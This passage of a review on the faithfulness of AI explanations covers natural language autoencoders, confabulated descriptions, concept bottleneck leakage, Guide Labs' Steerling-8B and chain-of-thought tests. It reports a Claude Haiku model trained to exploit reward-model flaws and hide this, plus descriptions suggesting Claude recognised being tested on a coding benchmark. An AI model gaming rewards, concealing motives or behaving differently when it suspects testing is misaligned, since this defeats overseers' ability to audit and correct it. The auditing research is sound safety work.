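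To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the resulting activations. They added a scaled-up copy of that difference to the model's real activation at the line break. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

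Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the edit might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" regardless of what it had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem by using an edit that mentions no particular answer. The user asks Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a formula in the instructions rewards even ones, and the model usually answers with an even number. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, odd answers became more common. But this behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

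### Russian replies and a hidden motive

The autoencoders have also helped to debug a model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, the one obvious cue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. Descriptions from four other conversations, which switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, also named the eventual language early and rarely mentioned any other.

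This pattern made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

A more controlled test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Some of its training documents described an invented Oxford study of 52 flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these flaws and to hide this. A language model acting as an auditor had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour. Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability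 tools.

The autoencoder did not help auditors find noticeably more of the individual quirks, and its explanations mentioned reward models only when they were generated from a layer near the middle of the network. The researchers also built the verbalizer from the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the invented study. The explanations may therefore reflect that knowledge as well as the activation.

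*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this complication by applying verbalizers to models they were not trained on. After the verbalizer was trained, each model was taught to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The descriptions still named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizer's training could not have taught it which word was secret, though the hints may have helped it guess. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that an autoencoder usually keeps working on lightly retrained versions of its original model. Reconstruction was clearly worse only for the largest of the four models tested.

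### Invented details

The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description of a text on Korean history included a reference to a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extracted the checkable claims from descriptions written for Opus 4.6 and compared them with the source texts. About 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, but only 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details were. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject.

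True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Neither sign reliably identifies a true claim in a single case. The rate of false claims nevertheless stayed roughly flat with further training.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. They found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Yet a language model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten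 candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders themselves, false claims, unsupported claims and writing faults all became more common as the reconstruction improved.

These figures measure how well descriptions match the source text, not how well they match what the model was computing. An accurate report that the model planned to write "rabbit" could count as unsupported if the word had not yet appeared. But that can't explain three wrong names for a singer. A reader who finds so many errors in the easily checked claims has little reason to trust the others.

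Lek and colleagues also tried a different reward, based on how well a description helps remove random noise from the activation. On Gemma 3 12B, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims to 61%, from 78% in their own retrained version, and the descriptions stayed about as useful. This was a clear improvement, but most of the claims still had no support in the text.

### A description that identifies a state without explaining it

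Šekrst and Geld argue that even an excellent reconstruction would not show that a description is faithful. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description that identifies it, even if the description is wrong about what the activation does.

One example is a description saying that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone may be enough to locate the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction, whether or not the claim was true. Researchers could distinguish the two claims by intervening on the state, because the claims predict different effects on behaviour.

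*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) supports part of this argument. Zhang and Turner trained two autoencoders for a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They gave one the usual warm start and started the other from summaries in which Claude had been told to make every statement false. After reinforcement learning, the normal version reached an FVE of 0.70 and the other reached 0.68, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

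A likely reason is that the false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. In a separate run, Zhang and Turner kept only the final paragraph of each summary, the one about the last word, and still reached an FVE of 0.67. The reward does remove text that carries no information. When they ended every summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within the first 12% of training. But a false statement can remain if it varies with the activation in a way the reconstructor can learn to use.

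Anthropic's researchers advise people to look for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims, and to treat the descriptions as hypotheses for other methods to check, even when the reconstruction is good. They checked each of their main cases by changing activations, searching the training data or, when Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's result, tracing an attribution graph. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge this, and they accept that the edits to "rabbit" and "rewarded" changed what the model did. But they point out that the model's behaviour confirmed the descriptions, and that the reconstruction score could not have done so. They also think the edit about rewards has a weaker reading, in which the model responded to the added activation as it would to an instruction saying that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the state affects the choice of number, but not that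 the state is a belief about rewards.

The checks are weakest where developers most want to use the tool. Anthropic reports that descriptions for 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark indicated that Claude recognised it was being tested, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe whether the model believes this, so the researchers made changes that ought to affect the belief. They made the test prompts more realistic and pushed activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The rate generally changed as expected, although several of the differences for the more realistic prompts were within the noise. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark format would have changed in the same way.

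The descriptions seldom state a cause. Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations by editing prompts, and gave a predictor access to an autoencoder. In the cases where an edit changed the model's behaviour, the descriptions explicitly stated that the edited feature caused the behaviour only 0.6% of the time. They usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, so the predictor had to infer the connection, and its predictions were no better than those it made from the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues also found that a Claude Opus model could guess the causes in four of Anthropic's published cases from a description of the behaviour. The causes may well be correct, but an investigator might have thought of them without the autoencoder.

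Šekrst and Geld propose using the reconstructor to test the doubtful part of a description. An investigator would edit only the claim about what the state does, then compare the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. If they are the same, the score does not support the claim. If they differ, the investigator can add the difference to the model's activation, as in the rabbit experiment, and see whether the behaviour changes as it should if the claim is true. When the claim is about why a screening model said "Yes", the investigator can observe the verdict, but when the claim is that a model is hiding a goal, the investigator first has to know what the model would do differently without that goal.

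## The view that models must be built to be explainable

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that nobody should rely on post-hoc explanations when a decision can do serious harm, as in criminal justice or medicine. It recommends using a model that people can read instead, because such a model is its own explanation.

Rudin points out that an explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The imitation must be wrong in some cases, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If it is right in 90% of cases, a person who receives one explanation can't tell whether it belongs to the other 10%. The simpler model can also match the original's outputs while relying on different inputs. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a tool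 for predicting reoffending, and accused COMPAS of depending on race because the simple model did. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data.

This is a good argument against imitations, but it does not apply to every post-hoc explanation. For example, the statement that deleting the word "Woman" raises the probability of "Yes" by 10 points leaves out nearly everything about the model but can still be exactly true.

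Rudin's alternative to COMPAS has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. (If clerks mistype 1% of those, about 73% of the forms will contain an error.) The program that found the rules searches for the list that minimises

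$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, it adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, and cites her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. Different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Interpretable models helped the team find mistakes in that data, and correcting them improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the rule would require sellers to report how well an interpretable model performs.

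Most of this evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. A résumé has no such columns, and three rules about single words would capture little of its meaning. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on images, though she thinks some kinds of interpretability can be built in without losing accuracy. Anyone who applies her argument to language models has to show that this is also possible for text.

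### Three alternatives to the old division

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanation and building models to be explainable have both failed. Researchers keep proposing post-hoc methods that other researchers then debunk, while designers of explainable models make one part of a network readable and leave the rest opaque. Neural module networks, for example, answer a question by running a readable program such as "find, then filter, then take the largest number". But each step is itself a neural network, and there is little guarantee that the step called "filter" actually does any filtering.

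The paper agrees with one side that researchers should not expect to explain a model that nobody designed to be explainable, and with the other that they should not have to give up general-purpose networks. It describes three ways to train an ordinary network to be easier to explain.

One approach is to train the model until a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it. For example, an explainer selects a few tokens from the input, and the model learns to predict the answer from those alone. But if the two are trained together, the explainer can learn to encode the answer in its choice of tokens. It might highlight a comma whenever the answer should be "Yes" and a full stop whenever it should be "No". The model would depend entirely on the highlighted tokens, but they would not explain the answer. Training the two separately prevents this, but the explanations may still fail on unfamiliar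 inputs.

Another approach is to train the model to explain itself in words. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues knew of no way to make such explanations faithful, because the training examples come from people, who don't know how the model works. The explainer models trained on the results of patching experiments are a later attempt to get around this problem.

The remaining, more modest proposal is to build a model for which measuring an explanation's faithfulness takes little compute, and then to search for explanations that score well.

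### Training on masked text

Three of the same researchers had already built such a model. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) wanted a deletion test that keeps the same model, unlike the retraining test of Hooker and colleagues, and doesn't give it unfamiliar text with words missing. So they also trained the model on text with words masked.

They used RoBERTa, which is trained to fill in masked tokens. That training masks only about 15% of the tokens, while a deletion test may mask all of them, and a model can forget what the mask means when it is adapted to a new task. So while adapting RoBERTa, they left half of each batch unmasked. For each example in the other half, they picked a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and masked that share of the tokens.

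One test of an explanation masks the group of tokens it ranks highest, recomputes the explanation on the remaining tokens, and repeats until every token is masked. A baseline masks randomly chosen tokens instead. If the model's accuracy falls faster under the explanation's ranking than under the baseline, the explanation has identified tokens that matter to this model. The score is the area between the two accuracy curves, so a method no better than chance scores 0.

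Across 16 classification datasets, masked training did not reduce accuracy on intact text, though it took about twice as long. When all the words were masked, models with ordinary training did worse than always guessing the most common answer, so the masking itself was distorting their predictions. Models with masked training did not have this problem. In a statistical comparison, their activations on partly masked texts also resembled those on training texts.

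On film reviews, removing one word at a time scored 51.6, integrated gradients 31.8, and input times gradient −3.7, which is worse than choosing words at random. On a set of artificial stories with questions, integrated gradients and removing single words both scored about 40. A search for the masking order that does the most damage scored highest on both, with 56.4 and 41.1, partly because it optimises the same score used to evaluate it.

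An employer could use this method to check the highlights on one applicant's résumé with the same model that made the decision. A high score shows that the highlighted words mattered, but not what the model did with them, and some decisions may have no good explanation in terms of single words. The method applies to models that fill in gaps and sort texts into classes. Madsen and colleagues left models that write text from left to right for later work.

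### Decisions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model brings some of the readability of Rudin's rules to text and images. One network scores the input on concepts that people have named in advance, and a second, simpler part calculates the answer from those scores. A model that screens job applicants might score each one on experience, qualifications and leadership, then add up the scores with fixed weights. The recruiter can read the weights and correct a concept score that looks wrong.

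The weakness of this design is leakage, which happens when a concept's score contains information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose the leadership score is 0.81 for men who have led a team and 0.79 for women who have. Both scores mean that the applicant is a leader, but the second part of the model can use the difference to distinguish men from women.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) discusses an extreme case in which a model classifies handwritten digits as odd or even. Its only concepts are "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", and the images contain neither digit. The correct scores are therefore always zero and cannot help the model tell odd from even. But tiny differences in the model's unrounded scores reveal the digit, so it predicts better from them than from rounded scores. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 reduces this leakage, though according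 to the paper, leakage may still be a problem. Making the concepts uncorrelated does not fully prevent it either.

Leakage is hard to notice because it does not make the model's answers worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that gets a person's gender right by storing the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that leakage also makes a model harder to interpret and to intervene on. For example, a recruiter who corrected the score for "young" would also change whatever other information it contained.

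*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the usual ways to train the two parts. If developers train the second part on the correct concept labels, it never learns to use small differences in the predicted scores. It can learn to use those differences if developers train it on the predicted scores or train both parts together.

Leakage can now be tested directly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels are unrelated to the images. On a dataset with ten classes, a model that decides only by its concepts should then be right 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while an older design leaked strongly because its second part predicted the class from unrounded concept scores. Some image classifiers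 can therefore avoid leakage, but a claim to have avoided it needs a test of this kind.

### Five conditions for an explainable model

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs applied the idea to a full language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026). The company sells this approach, and its product, Clarity, serves the model described in the paper, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that such models can compete.

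The paper attributes the failures of post-hoc methods to a single cause: ordinary training rewards only prediction. It doesn't give the model's variables a meaning, teach the model what a missing word is, or tie the model's written reasons to its computation, so post-hoc methods are used to find things that training never put there. Even a faithful explanation may be arbitrary, because two models with the same accuracy can work differently inside and yield contradictory explanations of the same case.

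Guide Labs therefore sets five conditions that training should guarantee. The right-hand column below shows how an explanation of a screening decision could break each one.

| Condition | What it requires | How an explanation could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The model computes its output from the variables named in the explanation | It cites a measure of experience that an outside program extracted and the model never uses |
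| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it | It credits experience with 2.1 points, but removing experience lowers the logit by 0.3 |
| Validity | Training included changes of the kind used in the test | The test masks half the résumé, and the model has never processed text with gaps |
| Interpretation | The label accurately describes the variable | The variable labelled "experience" also contains the applicant's gender |
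| Coverage | The named variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest | The named concepts account for 5% of the logit |

Agreement has an exact form. If $\Delta\ell_y$ is the measured change in the logit of token $y$ and $\hat\Delta\ell_y$ is the change that the explanation predicts, then

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat\Delta \ell_y| \le \xi$$

where $\xi$ is a tolerance chosen in advance.

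The first three conditions concern cause and effect, and the last two concern meaning. Separating them is useful because an explanation can be right about one and wrong about the other. For example, if a variable named "experience" also contains gender, the explanation may predict exactly what happens when an engineer removes the variable but still mislead a recruiter who reads its name.

As a built-in explanation, attention weights satisfy nativeness because they take part in the computation, but they fail agreement because a large weight on a word does not predict that deleting the word will have a large effect on the output.

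### A sum of concepts and a residual

To meet these conditions, Guide Labs first had to label its training text with concepts. It used another language model to write about 500 million tags for 44 million short passages. A program then grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. Most are topics, and a few concern tone, references to demographic groups or safety. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

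The company had people check the names. Annotators saw only the words unusually common in passages with a given label, and 55% of their responses said that the words formed a recognisable concept. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts. This is good evidence that the naming procedure works, though it covers about a thousandth of the library and tests how well the labels fit text, not how the model uses them.

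The concept layer sits between the last ordinary layer and the output. It splits the final activation $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat k$ is a sum of directions for the labelled concepts, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. The second part, $\hat u$, is a similar sum for about 101,000 "unknown" concepts, which the model learns during training and which have no labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left. Since the logit of a token is $h \cdot W_y$, it splits in the same way:

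$$\ell_y = \hat k \cdot W_y + \hat u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Suppose a screening model's logit for "Yes" is 3.0. The labelled concept "work experience" contributes 2.1, an unlabelled concept contributes 0.4, and the residual contributes 0.5. Removing "work experience" should leave 0.9. If the logit for "No" stays at 1, the probability of "Yes" falls from 88% to about 48%, and the answer changes to "No". An engineer can predict this by subtraction and check it by running the model with the concept removed.

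The engineer has to hold the residual at 0.5 during the check. The residual is defined as whatever the concepts do not reproduce, so recomputing it after the removal would raise it to 2.6 and leave the logit at 3.0. For the same reason, the exact sum is weaker evidence than it looks. Even random directions would give an exact sum if a residual made up the difference, just as error terms make an attribution graph match the original model.

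Guide Labs recognises that the sum would be worthless if the residual, rather than the concepts, accounted for much of the output. Training therefore penalises the part of the activation that the unknown concepts fail to reproduce and randomly drops some of the residual so that the model can't depend on it.

The paper's measure is the concepts' share of the total size of the three contributions, which in the example is 2.5 out of 3.0, or 83%. The share was 87.6% for the finished model and 89.3% after training to follow instructions. But it includes the unlabelled concepts. In the example, the concept that a recruiter could read accounts for only 70% of the total, and the corresponding figure for the real model can't be worked out from the 87.6%.

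### Steerling-8B and the price of the concept layer

The model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. It first trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with more mathematics and code. It is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, instead of always writing the next token. It therefore trains on text with gaps at every masking rate, so deleting a word is a fair test, as it was for the masked version of RoBERTa.

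For scores on input words, however, the paper uses integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline. This method runs the model on blends of a mask and a word, which never occur in training, although masks and words themselves occur often. Masking the word outright would satisfy the validity condition better.

The table gives average benchmark scores for Steerling-8B and open models of similar size, most of which took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. The scores in the two columns are averages over different sets of tests.

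| Model | Base model, seven benchmarks | After instruction training, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs describes Steerling-8B's score in the first column as within about 10% of the other models' average. That average includes two older models that Steerling-8B beats. Steerling-8B trails the other three by 8 to 16 points, and by 18 to 22 points after instruction training. These comparisons can't show how much the concept layer lowers performance, because the other models also had more training and different data.

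Smaller models provide a fairer comparison. The researchers trained left-to-right models and diffusion models, with and without the concept layer, at several sizes and with different amounts of computation. For left-to-right models, ten times as much computation reduced the prediction error by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the figures were about 11% and 15%. The company concludes that interpretability reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models scale.

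The slightly faster improvement with the layer is probably not a real advantage. Every model used the same library of concepts, which made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. As the paper acknowledges, this put the small models at a disadvantage that shrank as model size increased. Steerling-8B also used about 250 times the largest budget planned for these experiments. Its error was 2.72, slightly higher than the 2.61 predicted from the small models.

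The four measures of interpretability also improved with more computation. Larger models identified concepts more accurately, separated labelled from unlabelled concepts better, and relied less on the residual. The words each concept made more likely also matched its name better. Another language model rated this match 3.77 out of 5 for Steerling-8B, so many concepts still promote some unrelated words.

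One experiment does suggest a trade-off between interpretability and capability. The researchers removed the residual from a smaller model to force every prediction through the concepts. The model lost so much capability that they kept the residual in the larger one.

### Below the concept layer

Steerling-8B still has ordinary opaque layers, which determine how strongly each concept is present. Suppose those layers give a lower score for "work experience" when the applicant has a woman's name. The concept layer would correctly show that the verdict depended on work experience, but the explanation would miss the discrimination in the earlier layers. Guide Labs reasonably replies that it promised only reliable answers to specified questions, not to make the whole model understandable. The model does allow a partial remedy, because an employer can mask the name and see whether the experience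 score changes, though the employer must first suspect that the name matters.

The company also considers leakage a failure of the interpretation condition, and uses three defences against it during training. It compares each concept's score with the labels and penalises overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts. Early in training, it also often replaces the predicted concepts with the correct ones, so that the output layer can't learn to read hidden information from the predictions.

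These defences are weaker in the finished model. The second stage of training phases out the correct labels because they won't be available when the model is in use. From then on, the output layer learns from the model's own unrounded scores, which are the usual route for leakage. The overlap measure improved from 1.91 to 1.55 during that stage, but worsened to 2.86 after instruction training. It also can't detect information about gender inside "work experience", because it only compares the labelled part with the unlabelled part. A test with shuffled labels would address this more directly, and would take little enough compute to try on the smaller models.

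The residual raises a related problem. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes such bypasses as a direct route for information to reach the prediction without passing through any concept. In Steerling-8B, this route is at least visible because the explanation includes its size.

Changing the model's behaviour through its concepts has also been harder than the exact sum suggests. The researchers tried to make the model write about a concept by adding the concept's direction to its earlier layers. After the first stage of training, this did not work at any strength for about a third of the less common concepts, and the text that did mention the concept was less fluent. The researchers traced this to a breach of their validity condition, because the model had never processed such additions in training, so they added short practice phases to the second stage.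 In a trial run, these phases raised the combined score for relevance and fluency from 1.09 to 1.19 out of 2. The full second stage, which also changed the data and other settings, raised the score from 1.02 to 1.15. Before that stage, naming the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16.

In 2024, Madsen and colleagues warned that new approaches would come with new arguments for their faithfulness, whose flaws would be hard to see because the arguments were unfamiliar. They recommended defining faithfulness in specific, measurable terms from the start. Steerling-8B meets that standard better than attention did, because its conditions are explicit and outsiders can test them on the released model.

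The main reason for doubt is still Steerling-8B's size. It is far smaller than the leading commercial models, and it was trained only to imitate good answers, without the reinforcement learning that developers now use to teach models to reason. Guide Labs argues from its scaling results that a much larger version is feasible, and estimates that the concept layer would make up less than 1% of such a model. Training a second 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the concept layer would measure how much the layer reduces performance, and would be cheaper than building the larger version. The first stage of Steerling-8B's training took 320 chips about 21 days.

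## Which tests can show that an explanation is faithful

The five views rely on different kinds of evidence, from the effect of deleting a word or changing an activation to how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behavior.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. There is no readable record of the model's true reasoning to settle the conflict, so researchers have to examine what each test assumes and whether it gives the right result in the few cases where they know whether an explanation is faithful.

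### Three assumptions about how models reason

Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests in use by 2020 rested on three assumptions, which they set out without necessarily endorsing them.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method must be unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter used this kind of argument when they trained networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. The assumption also supports a test called fidelity, for explanations that can make decisions themselves, such as a list of rules. Fidelity is the share of the model's decisions that the explanation reproduces.

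But two models can give the same output for every input and still work differently. One example is Geiger and colleagues' shape-comparing network and a lookup table of the correct answers to its task. A good method should explain the two differently, but this test would penalize it for doing so.

Herrewijnen and colleagues object that the same language model can give different outputs, with different explanations, when it is run repeatedly on the same input. If a screening model accepts an applicant on seven runs out of ten, a single run can't establish what the model predicts, let alone whether another model predicts the same. They want evaluators to account for this variation.

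The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an evaluator can alter the input slightly, confirm that the output is unchanged, and check whether the explanation is unchanged too. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this test is better for refuting an explanation method than for supporting it, since one bad case refutes the method but support would require checking a huge number of inputs. The test is also hard to apply to text, because words can't vary by tiny amounts as pixel brightness can.

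Herrewijnen and colleagues question what counts as a "similar" input for a language model. Removing a comma can change a model's output, and so can asking it to explain itself. Removing a comma might also change the model's reasoning but not its answer, and a faithful explanation should then change too. Evaluators therefore need to measure separately how sensitive the model is to wording.

Deletion tests, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, rely on the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The phrase "not bad" breaks this assumption because the effect of each word depends on the other.

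Deletion has a further problem with language models, which may ignore the input and answer from memory. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite models that still predict a review's sentiment after every word expressing sentiment is deleted. They acknowledge that this could count against an explanation that credited those words, but the model may have used the words when they were present and guessed when they were missing. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that GPT-2 small usually relies on, other heads took over. The deletion test can't show whether the model used the deleted words in the original review. Damaged text may also make a model refuse to answer, which would look like a large effect of the missing words.

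### Degrees of faithfulness

None of the assumptions holds everywhere, so a critic can always find a case where a given method fails. Jacovi and Goldberg thought the field had fallen into an unproductive habit of looking for such cases. Like Rudin, they held that a simplified account of a model must be wrong on some inputs. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for measures that could show when a method is faithful enough to use.

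They suggested grading faithfulness in two ways. One is by model and task, since a method might work for the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. The other is by region of the input space, down to a single input. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrowest version, deciding whether one particular chain of thought is faithful. This is usually what a user wants to know. A rejected applicant, for example, gains little from learning that a model's explanations are faithful on average.

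A faithfulness score still has to be interpretable. If the highlights on a résumé score 0.6, the employer has to know what kinds of error that score allows, and that depends on whether the test measures faithfulness.

### Changing the input

Nearly all current tests of written explanations involve changing the input, the written reasoning, the model's weights or its activations, and observing the result.

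Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP compares how much each input word contributes to the model's answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. The evaluator estimates these contributions, as Shapley values, by hiding input words. The score is the cosine similarity between the two lists of values, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal.

Suppose an applicant's name, experience and degree contribute 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to a verdict, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the explanation. The cosine similarity is about 0.48, which suggests that the explanation relied on different parts of the résumé than the verdict did. However, the test compares what influenced the two texts, not what the explanation claims. If the name influenced both equally, the score would be high even if the explanation never mentioned it.

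Other input tests insert a hint that favours one answer and check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. The result depends on what counts as acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning in which a hint had influenced the model. The classifiers counted between 69.7% and 82.6% of the pieces as faithful, and they ranked some models differently. One classifier looked only for words referring to the hint and did not require the reasoning to say that the hint affected the answer. The paper recommends reporting the whole range.

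### Changing the written reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues proposed four tests of how altering a model's chain of thought affects its answer. Early answering cuts the chain short. Adding mistakes puts an error into one step and lets the model continue from there. The filler-token test replaces the whole chain with meaningless symbols such as dots. Paraphrasing rewords the beginning of the chain and lets the model write the rest. The answer should stay the same after paraphrasing, but the other three changes should affect it if the model was using its reasoning.

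Later versions measure probabilities instead of only recording whether the answer changed. If $\hat z$ is the probability of the original answer with the intact chain and $\hat z'$ is its probability with the altered one, the score is

$$\hat z - \hat z'$$

A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 after its own reasoning and 0.50 after a row of dots scores 0.40.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, object that deleting a step from the written chain does not delete it from the model. The model may still have the missing fact in its weights and use it, so a faithful chain can look irrelevant. Inserting a mistake can make an unfaithful chain look faithful, if the model follows the mistake instead of the reasoning it would otherwise have used. They say these tests measure contextual faithfulness,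 as opposed to parametric faithfulness, which is whether the chain matches the knowledge stored in the model's weights.

### Changing the weights

To test parametric faithfulness, Tutek and colleagues make the model forget a step of its reasoning. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once with a chain of thought and once for a direct answer, and keep the question only if the answers agree. They then split the chain into sentences and, for each one, briefly train a fresh copy of the original model to give that sentence a lower probability. The training targets only content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, so that the model loses the information but can still write reasoning. A penalty discourages changes in the model's behavior on four steps from other questions.

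They then ask the question again, requesting a direct answer. If forgetting at least one sentence changes the answer, they count the whole chain as faithful. A softer score for each sentence measures how far the probability of the original answer falls.

The method needs controls because a model damaged by unlearning might change its answer for reasons unrelated to the target step. On OpenBookQA, a dataset of science questions, unlearning cut the probability of the target step by 44% for Llama 3 8B. The model kept 97.7% of its answers to unrelated questions from the same dataset, and its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

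Unlearning changed the answer for 44% of this model's chains on OpenBookQA, while adding mistakes changed it for 18%. Across four models and four datasets, unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of chains, and it changed more answers than adding mistakes did in 12 of the 16 combinations. People's ratings of how well each step supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the softer score, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about human judges.

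Tutek and colleagues treat these percentages as a lower bound on faithfulness. If the answer does not change, the chain may be unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have failed, or the model may have had another valid route to the same answer. The bound holds only if the changes come from forgetting the step. If a model changes 2.3% of unrelated answers and the attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts would change the answer by chance about 11% of the time. That is well below 44%, but longer chains have more sentences and therefore more chances to pass by accident.

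A more serious limit is that the test keeps only questions the model answers the same way without reasoning, so it leaves out the cases in which writing the steps changed the answer. The test is also hard to apply to arithmetic, where forgetting a number in one step would disrupt many other calculations.

### Changing the activations

Activation patching can test a written explanation as well as a proposed circuit. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes a way to put its effects on a common scale. If $\ell$ is the model's score for the right answer, the effect of copying an activation from a clean run into a corrupted one is

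$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}}-\ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the answer.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) uses patching to find which activations cause the model's answer and which cause its explanation, then scores how consistent the two patterns are. This method avoids damaged text and examines the model's internal computation directly. Among models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, those with alignment training tended to score higher. The measure shares a weakness with CC-SHAP, which is that an answer and an explanation can have the same causes even if the explanation describes them falsely.

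### Berlin, London and the capital of France

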